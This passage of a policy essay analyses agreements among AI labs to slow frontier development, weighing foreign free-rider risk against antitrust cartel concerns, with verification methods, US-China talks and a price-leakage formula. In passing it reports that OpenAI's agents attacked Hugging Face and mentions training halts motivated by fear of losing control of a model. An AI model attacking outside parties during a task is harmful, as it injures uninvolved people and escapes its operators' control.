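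U.S. export controls in the summer of 2026 provide some evidence of how much a short interruption hurts a lab. Fortune reported that they took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models off the market entirely for 18 days. This was harsher than a testing period, because customers lost products they were already using. Anthropic still gained more of Ramp's business customers in July than any other lab, but Fable 5 made up so little of their use that most could carry on as usual. A delay to a cheaper, more widely used model would probably hurt more.

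The delay also gives security teams time to prepare, if the labs give them access to the model during testing. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, points out that staged release works much less well if those teams are still dealing with Mythos when an open-source equivalent appears. Testing doesn't postpone the Chinese equivalent unless its developer learns from the American model, but early access lets the teams start sooner.

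### Halts that a test triggers

An agreement to halt at a capability threshold does not expose its signatories to foreign rivals until a model crosses that threshold. After that, the exposure depends on how long the halt lasts and whether it covers research or only release.

If American labs had agreed to halt when a model could build complete cyberattack tools, Anthropic's Mythos Preview might have triggered the halt in the spring of 2026, five months before Zhipu's open-weight model roughly matched it. Zhipu might have needed longer without American models to learn from, but eventually the signatories would have been withholding a capability that anyone could download. The agreement therefore needs a term for what happens when an outsider reaches the same capability. A ban on release would achieve much less by then, though a halt in training could still make sense if the signatories feared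 losing control of the next model.

Disputes over lifting the halt would add to signatories' exposure. Amodei's proposed legislation would let the government block releases and internal training that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure that avoids secret and arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports the power but thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable because people know so little about measuring these risks. If officials took three months to decide that a model was safe after all, Chinese developers would have three months to catch up. A deadline for the decision would help, provided that missing it didn't automatically end the halt.

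### Limits on automated research

Amodei's main proposal for a speed limit would legally require labs to wait before using a new model for research, as Anthropic already does for 14 days. The required wait would be longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland projects that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay equals 50% to about 70% of a seven-month lead. These are median projections with wide uncertainty, and they assume that labs apply the wait to every small improvement.

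*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a stricter version, in which labs would not use a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after it finished training. An outsider might then have a better model for its research than the signatories could use.

A waiting period before signatories can use their new models for research could expose them to a foreign rival even if the rival's own models are worse. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes waiting periods that apply only inside a lab from uniform ones that also cover outside use. If OpenAI sells a model immediately but can't use it for research for nine months, a Chinese lab that gets access through an intermediary can use it on the first day. A uniform period closes this gap but also makes customers wait, so the signatories would reduce some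 of their technical exposure but add commercial exposure. They could instead sell the model with safeguards that block advanced AI research, if those safeguards worked.

A compute cap limits the share of a lab's chips that it may spend on making models more capable. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a lab cuts that share from 64% to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. With nearly 2.7 times as much computing power for customers, the lab could offer lower prices or higher usage limits. Chinese companies that sell cheap access to their models would then find it harder to compete, so signatories could win sales from outsiders while making slower technical progress than them.

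Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves itself very quickly, by about a year. If Chinese developers kept their usual pace during that year, they would close all or nearly all of the gap by most estimates. A cap is easier to abandon than a long halt because labs can reassign chips quickly when it ends, but they can't recover the experiments they didn't run.

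### The training pause

A pause could expose signatories the most and takes the longest to reverse, because the labs still have to train and test the next model after it ends. Leicht calls it a blunder to halt and then resume from a worse position.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried about pacing in general. Parrack argues that America's main advantage is having about nine times China's AI computing power, not being a few months ahead in research. Signatories would keep their chips during a slowdown, so they could pull ahead again even if Chinese models caught up.

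Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power when the United States can't. If four equal American labs share nine units of computing power and one Chinese project has a single unit, each American lab has only 2.25 times as much as the project. Export controls could also fail, and the United States could lose its lead by accident. The American lead in computing power is a good reason to think that a short pause is recoverable. That reason is much weaker if whoever first automates AI research gains an advantage that others can't overcome, because extra chips would then help a lab only if it could use them before a rival gained that advantage.

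### Clauses that limit exposure

Signatories could address the foreign free-rider objection in the agreement itself by promising to slow down only while it is safe to do so. But the clauses tied most closely to China's actions are also the easiest to manipulate.

One possible clause would restrict only models more capable than the best non-signatory's model. American labs could then always match the best Chinese model, but China could erase their lead, because the clause would restrict any model that put them ahead. To keep a lead, the signatories would need a margin, such as a right to stay four months ahead.

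The clause would also weaken the signatories' interest in security. If a Chinese lab distilled an American model, the best outsider's level would rise and the signatories could advance further. A signatory that disliked the agreement would therefore gain from leaks, at least until its competitors noticed. So the labs shouldn't adopt this clause without a common security standard.

A related clause would end the agreement when the signatories' lead over foreign rivals falls below a set size. Suppose the limit is four months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose and eight months behind on the tests the government chose, so the agreement would end under DeepSeek's tests and continue under the government's. A signatory that wanted to leave would prefer to use DeepSeek's tests.

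The labs can name the tests and the tester in advance, and use private tasks that nobody can train for. That addresses cherry-picking, but American labs would still see most Chinese models only after release, while knowing how good their own unreleased models are. If a Chinese lab held back a model for four months, as Anthropic did with its first Mythos-class models, a measured American lead of four months would actually be zero.

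The clause also rewards such secrecy, since a Chinese lab that hides its best model keeps the Americans waiting while it uses the model for its own research. Hiding the model has a drawback, because Chinese labs have won developers and attention largely by publishing good models. A state-backed lab that cared more about catching up than about customers might hide it anyway. Intelligence agencies could look for other signs of a hidden model, such as large purchases of chips, and the labs could set a higher limit to allow for what they can't see.

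**Automatic expiry** limits how much lead signatories can lose, even if Chinese labs conceal their progress. At current speeds, a three-month pause would reduce their lead by at most about three months, and anyone can check when it ends. But signatories can spend the pause buying chips and preparing large training runs, then start them all the day it ends. They may also do little safety work if they know the restriction will end whatever they find. Short terms that signatories have to renew would help by giving them a chance to review the evidence each time, but would also let one reluctant lab end the agreement for everyone.

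A **minimum number of signatories** mainly protects labs from American rivals that don't sign. The agreement would take effect only when, for example, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI had all signed. This condition is easy to verify, but a minimum share of computing power would be better, since four small labs could satisfy a count of companies. The last lab to sign can also demand special terms. The condition gives no protection against Chinese developers unless they are among the required signatories. In the essay that Felstead quotes, Anthropic wanted a pause to include well-resourced labs "in multiple countries" that could all check that the others had stopped.

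Admitting foreign firms would address the free-rider objection most directly, because a Chinese signatory would no longer be an outsider. The effect on the American lead would depend on the terms. A common speed limit that halved every lab's rate of progress would keep the American labs ahead, while a common ceiling on model capability would let Chinese developers catch up with them. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. If so, China is more likely to refuse a speed limit than a ceiling, even though American politicians would find the speed limit easier to accept.

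A Chinese company could also join for the information and break the other promises. The labs could admit it in stages, starting with incident reports and common refusal rules, and withhold unreleased models and security details until it had a record of compliance. The company would have to sign for its affiliates too. Otherwise a sister company could train the restricted model while the signatory complied.

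Of these clauses, a short expiry date looks like the most dependable protection. A limit based on the lead could also help if the labs set it well above what they think they need.

### How to check a Chinese signatory

josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, argues that one country can't make a slowdown work alone, and reviews ways to verify one both with and without the other side's help.

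Without Chinese help, American analysts can watch for new data centers and follow chip sales. But the satellite study of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia could only estimate the site's computing power within a wide range, and it could not establish whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions. Satellites might reveal a huge new training site, but probably not a forbidden training run in an existing one.

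Inspectors with access to a company's records could learn more. Larsen and Dean want each company to log its computing work, including the chip-hours each job uses, and to publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. In their supplements, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies did try to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's computing power, a company capped at 15% could secretly use 21%, two fifths more than the agreement allows. The slowdown would be smaller than promised but still substantial.

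Leicht thinks limits of this kind are easy to game, and they would be harder to enforce in China than in California. Auditors would need to know about every data center a company uses, including those it rents abroad. Beijing and Washington would each suspect the other's inspectors of spying. Both might more readily accept neutral auditors who could see computing records but not model weights or research plans.

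Some terms can be checked from outside a lab. Anyone with access to a released model can test whether it follows the refusal rules, and customers can see when a company puts a model on sale. It would be much harder to show that a Chinese lab had waited 60 days before using a new model in its own research, since inspectors would have to know which model its engineers used and what for. Chinese compliance is therefore hardest to verify on the terms that expose American labs most. A training pause is a partial exception, because a very large run needs many chips for a long time, which makes it easier to detect.

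### What the talks with China offer

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI safety, but by early December 2026 they had not agreed on any limit to the pace of development. An earlier attempt began in May 2024, when their officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not survive the change of American administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

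During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue on AI, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington in September, both governments announced that the dialogue would cover risks and benefits and hold its next meeting by November. They also promised a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China still called it AI in its statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

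The channel is a small version of the first term in the table. It requires little of either country, and neither has to slow down to use it. But Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. If a Chinese lab's agents attacked American companies as OpenAI's attacked Hugging Face, a quick explanation could keep Washington from mistaking an accident for an attack by the Chinese government. Using the channel would also give both governments some practice in sharing awkward information, which they would need before any agreement on pace.

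Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not start major military operations by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

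Even a detailed version of the agreement would not resolve the free-rider objection, because it would cover how armies use AI, not how fast companies develop it. A Chinese lab could train the world's most powerful model and still comply fully. Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

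BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi also agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI, but no published terms define them. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that they disagreed about regulation in general. Trump warned that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation to keep the technology under human control. Xi's position sounds closer to a pacing agreement, though the country that is behind gives up less by asking the one ahead to be careful.

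Chips are the main American bargaining tool. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. The dispute over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the summit (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Salib thinks the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. Amodei also wants to combine talks with firm export controls, and he backs three chip bills that Mowshowitz lists.

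Export controls on chips reduce the signatories' exposure even if the talks fail, because they slow the outsider, but they have limits as a bargaining tool. Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, but a country determined to do without American chips will give up less to get them. And if Washington says it will never relax the controls, it can't offer to relax them in return for a slowdown.

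The talks could still prepare for an agreement that neither government wants yet. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the two countries use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to verify them. Auditors could test these methods on a few data centers in each country before anyone promised to slow down.

A limit on self-improving AI might be easier to negotiate than the rivalry between the United States and China suggests. Astral Codex Ten argues that Chinese leaders don't really believe in recursive self-improvement. If so, they might agree to restrict something they don't expect to work, though they would also see little reason to accept foreign inspectors. They could change their minds quickly if an American lab showed that recursive self-improvement works.

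Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne lists tariffs and the trade truce as unresolved issues for that meeting but mentions no proposal on the pace of AI.

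## Would an exemption shelter a cartel?

The foreign free-rider objection assumes that a safety agreement would hurt the companies that sign it. Many American critics fear instead that it would enrich those companies at their customers' expense. An exemption for joint delays could do that, especially if it were broad, secret or permanent. How much the companies could gain depends partly on Chinese competition, so it is hard to argue both objections in their strongest form, although both can be right about a long training pause.

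### How restraint can pay

Suppose four labs of equal size each plan to spend $2 billion on a better model, mainly to take customers from one another. If all four go ahead and the models are equally good, each lab has about the same customers as before and $2 billion less. If all four agree to wait, each saves the money, but their customers don't get the better model and probably don't get a price cut on the old one.

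Even if the labs never fixed a price, an agreement to hold back new models would remove some of the pressure behind recent price cuts. By Kharazian's figures, the average price of a million tokens fell by about a fifth in one month this autumn. In March, Baasch, the White House official, said that concentration "does not seem to be a problem here right now" and pointed to labs that overtake one another every week, Bloomberg Law reported. A pacing agreement would weaken that evidence.

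The subscribers in *Buist v. Anthropic* object to the same loss of competition. Huamani reports that they accept any lab's right to slow down by itself, but they reject a "shortcut" that replaces each company's accountability with collective restraint.

Newcomers could suffer too. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a Patriot Post column published under the name of the conservative commentator Erick Erickson, argues that audits are a fixed cost that a large company can easily absorb but a startup can't. A $10 million audit, for example, adds 0.5% to a $2 billion training budget and 20% to a $50 million one. Erickson disclosed that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column. That makes it poor evidence for its claims about who funds whom, but its argument about fixed costs is sound.

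The column and David Sacks both prefer product liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product does. Because liability grows with the harm, it burdens a small company with a harmless product less than paperwork would. Sacks told the labs to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He added that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Two labs that took this advice would be making the kind of agreement that Section 1 covers. Liability works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

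In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Washington Monthly, 2026), Hanley and Rao call the labs' request for an exemption "a ruse", though they still propose giving safety talks a structure until Washington has better leadership. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, says the AI giants want "cartel-like policy", according to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026).

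But the worry applies even when labs act in good faith. In the example above, a lab that cares about safety and a lab that cares only about money would both sign, and customers would lose the same model either way.

### Boilers and smog

Companies have misused safety rules before. In the 1960s a small company called Hydrolevel began selling a device that cut off a boiler's fuel, after a brief delay, when the water ran low. McDonnell & Miller, which had dominated the market for decades, lost an important customer to Hydrolevel in 1971.

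One of McDonnell & Miller's vice presidents was also vice chairman of the committee that interpreted the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler safety code. He helped draft a letter asking the society about such delays, and the committee's chairman prepared the answer. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used the answer to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device broke the safety code. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law, even if it had gained nothing, because the chairman and vice chairman had acted with its apparent authority.

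An AI testing body could have the same weakness. If employees of the leading labs decide how to interpret a common test, one of them may be able to make a startup's model look unsafe without any conspiracy among the rest. Hydrolevel could sue for damages, but a badly drafted exemption could take that remedy away from the startup.

An arrangement among American carmakers is closer to a pacing agreement. They had been sharing research and patents on smog controls since the 1950s. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest and their trade association, alleging that they had used this cooperation to avoid competing on the technology and to delay installing it. The companies settled that year without admitting wrongdoing, so the allegations were never tested at trial. The court's decree barred them from conspiring to hold back pollution controls.

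Competition from independent manufacturers had already shortened one of the delays. Early in 1964 the carmakers told California that they could fit exhaust controls to their 1967 models. In June the state approved devices from independent manufacturers, which triggered a requirement for exhaust controls on 1966 models. Within months the carmakers announced they could have their own systems ready a year earlier than planned.

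The carmakers were accused of delaying equipment that protected the public, whereas AI labs would be delaying products they consider dangerous. But officials would have the same difficulty with AI that they had with cars, because the companies that want more time know the most about how much they need.

The law on agreements with mixed motives is unsettled. *Should the First Amendment Protect Prosocial Cartels?* (Singh, 2026) uses the term "prosocial cartels" for coordinated conduct with both commercial and social aims, such as advertiser boycotts, and argues that courts should deny it free-speech immunity and judge it under the rule of reason. The rule of reason would be better for AI labs than the per se rule, but they would still have to overcome the Supreme Court's ruling against the engineers, who also said that competition endangered the public.

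### Who would police the signatories

Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators at each lab to address suspicion. Karpf doubts they would restrain anyone. Amodei bases the idea on bank supervisors, who have power because the law puts them there and the government can fine the bank. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the people they sit beside will eventually apply to join them, and if they earn the same, the money will probably come from funders with a stake in Anthropic.

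Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001, and blames this kind of capture on the lack of government enforcement. The comparison is a good warning, but it also shows that a legal requirement isn't enough. The law required Enron to have an outside auditor, but Enron chose Andersen and paid it for consulting as well as auditing. A law on embedded evaluators would therefore need to specify who appoints and pays them, and prevent a lab from dismissing evaluators it dislikes.

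Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but objects that every one of his proposals benefits Anthropic. That objection seems too strong when applied to the training delay Anthropic announced later, which gave its competitors time to catch up. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, shares the basic worry and wants regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. His argument is against self-policing and is compatible with a slowdown that Congress orders.

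Government involvement doesn't always reassure smaller companies, though. In August 2026 the White House met the largest AI companies to agree on the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the administration did not plan to publish the framework and that only a handful of companies attended the discussion. Much of the industry didn't know which models the framework covered, what its thresholds were, or which "trusted partners" would get early access to the most powerful models.

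Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. That could help small developers, who would face fewer hurdles than OpenAI. It could also hurt them, because some customers may prefer a closed model they think the government has approved. A startup looking for cheap tokens probably won't care about approval, but a bank might. The framework also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

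Although the framework is neither an antitrust exemption nor an agreement between competitors, a private safety agreement could draw the same complaint if its signatories knew the thresholds and other developers had to guess them. The simplest remedy is to publish the criteria, except for details that would help someone build a weapon, and let any developer request a test on the same terms.

### What the antitrust experts preferred

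In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI companies that agree safety requires them to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The panel could choose between leaving the law unchanged, because existing law is enough to distinguish real safety work from a cartel, and adding an exemption or guidance.

Most respondents preferred guidance to an exemption. One thought an ordinary standards organization could handle AI safety under current law. Another wanted prompt review letters or advisory opinions, partly because they would set limits as well as reassure companies. A third also favored review letters but wanted more confidence in the agencies that would write them. At least one was open to an exemption and feared a slippery slope if companies coordinated openly without clear permission.

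The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel and published anonymous answers without a tally, so the survey is useful for its arguments but not as a measure of what antitrust lawyers think. Guidance could help a lot with joint testing but little with a joint pause. An expert who wants guidance and no exemption is therefore in practice choosing joint testing without a joint pause, unless Congress orders one.

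### Would limits help challengers?

Supporters of pacing can reply that companies trying to protect their position would be unlikely to choose a limit on only the most capable models, because it hurts the leaders and helps everyone behind them. If the leading labs are four months ahead of a smaller American lab and all of them advance at the same speed, the smaller lab never catches up. If a limit stops the leaders for four months, the smaller lab catches up, and customers have another supplier of the best models.

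Whether an exemption would shelter a cartel depends on what the rule measures and who writes it. A limit based on training cost does not affect a small company until it can afford a huge training run, but one based on test scores could stop a startup that reaches a high score cheaply. A requirement to build expensive safeguards before releasing any model would favor the companies that already have them. The leading companies could also set the limit just above the models they were about to sell, and so give up very little.

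A more awkward problem for supporters is that the four months that let a small American lab catch up would also help Moonshot and DeepSeek, which are challengers too. A capability ceiling that better answers the cartel objection can therefore make the foreign free-rider objection stronger.

Other safeguards don't have this drawback:

- **Public notice** lets customers challenge a joint delay, though the Schiff–Banks bill would keep notices secret.
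- **A narrow purpose** makes it harder to attach other restrictions to a safety agreement, such as a deal on who serves hospitals.
- **Early expiry** limits the cost of a mistake, especially if someone other than the signatories has to find that the danger remains before they can renew.
- **Government presence** gives companies less room to discuss prices or customers.

The last of these is the least reliable. The Patriot Post column cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business and in 40 years never approved a new major carrier. Officials who work with the same few companies for years may come to see those companies' stability as the goal. An official whose only job was to speak for customers and newcomers would help, as would a right of appeal for excluded companies.

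The terms of the slowdown also matter. A compute cap like Larsen and Dean's should push prices down, whereas a cartel tries to raise them. If signatories kept cutting prices and raising usage limits during a slowdown, that would be fairly good evidence that they weren't using the slowdown to exploit their customers.

### How Chinese competition limits a cartel

Government officials often express both worries at once. Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said in April that the department wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space globally" but also wanted companies to avoid unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). These goals are compatible, but the two corresponding objections to a pause make different assumptions about the market.

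If Chinese models are close substitutes for American ones, customers can switch when American labs stop improving or charge too much, so the signatories lose sales and can't keep prices high for long. If Chinese models are poor substitutes, customers stay, and the signatories can overcharge them while Chinese companies gain few sales. A critic who tells Congress that American customers would switch to DeepSeek during a pause will therefore find it harder to argue that OpenAI could overcharge the same customers.

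The leakage formula can be extended to show how strong this tension is. Let each extra unit of foreign sales lower the American price by *g* dollars, just as each American unit lowers the foreign price. If the signatories sell one unit less and foreign firms don't react, the American price rises by $1. But *m* foreign firms respond by selling *g* × *m*/(*m* + 1) more units, and each of those lowers the American price by *g*. The price therefore rises by only

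1 − *g*² × *m*/(*m* + 1)

With four foreign firms, this gives:

| Similarity of foreign products | Share of the cut that outsiders replace | Price rise per unit cut |
|---|---|---|
| *g* = 0.2 | 16% | $0.97 |
| *g* = 0.5 | 40% | $0.80 |
| *g* = 0.7 | 56% | $0.61 |
| *g* = 0.9 | 72% | $0.35 |

The top and bottom rows show the tension. The signatories keep nearly all their power over price and outsiders gain little when products differ a lot, but if products are nearly the same, outsiders replace most of the cut and the signatories keep about a third of the price rise.

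At intermediate values of *g*, both objections are partly right, and each limits the other. At *g* = 0.5, outsiders replace 40% of the lost sales, and the signatories still get 80% of the price rise. As *g* falls, leakage shrinks in proportion to *g*, but the downward pressure on American prices shrinks in proportion to *g*², because a weaker foreign substitute attracts fewer new sales and each of those sales lowers the American price by less.

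The formula has the same simplifications as before. If SpaceXAI stayed out of the agreement, it would probably hold prices down more than any Chinese company would. Free open-weight models could also hold prices down more than the formula implies.

The two objections may also each apply to different customers. Chinese models already compete strongly for cheap, high-volume work, so a cartel would have little power there. Buyers of the most capable coding and agent models have fewer alternatives, so the signatories could exploit them more easily. An exemption could reduce both dangers by leaving labs free to release cheaper models below the safety limit. Customers with routine work would then pay less and have less reason to switch to a Chinese model.

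Restrictions on Chinese products would reduce leakage but make a cartel more powerful. If Congress barred banks and power companies from using Chinese models, those customers would have fewer alternatives when the American labs raised prices. Such restrictions would therefore give Congress more reason to attach strict safeguards to an exemption.

### Losing the lead without losing customers

The tension concerns sales and disappears when the worry is about capability. A laboratory that works only for the Chinese military may have no American customers, so it would put no pressure on American prices, but it could still use a training pause to catch up.

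A three-month halt in training could cut a seven-month American lead over China to four months, even if no customers switched to Chinese models. Meanwhile, American customers without an alternative could pay more than they would under competition, for models that had stopped improving. The cartel objection and the foreign free-rider objection would then both be right. Evidence that Americans rarely buy Chinese models would answer only the part of the free-rider objection that concerns sales.

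If the Chinese developer does want customers, the signatories have the most power over price early in the pause, when the developer's models are behind. As it catches up, its products become better substitutes, so that power fades and the signatories start to lose business. A developer that keeps its best model for the state never applies this competitive pressure.

American labs can keep their lead internally while they delay a release, but customers have to wait for models that already exist. The cartel objection to a release delay is therefore stronger than the foreign free-rider objection, and an exemption for release delays most needs public notice and a short time limit. Those safeguards would also protect customers during a training pause, but the signatories would need a way to resume training before they lost their lead.
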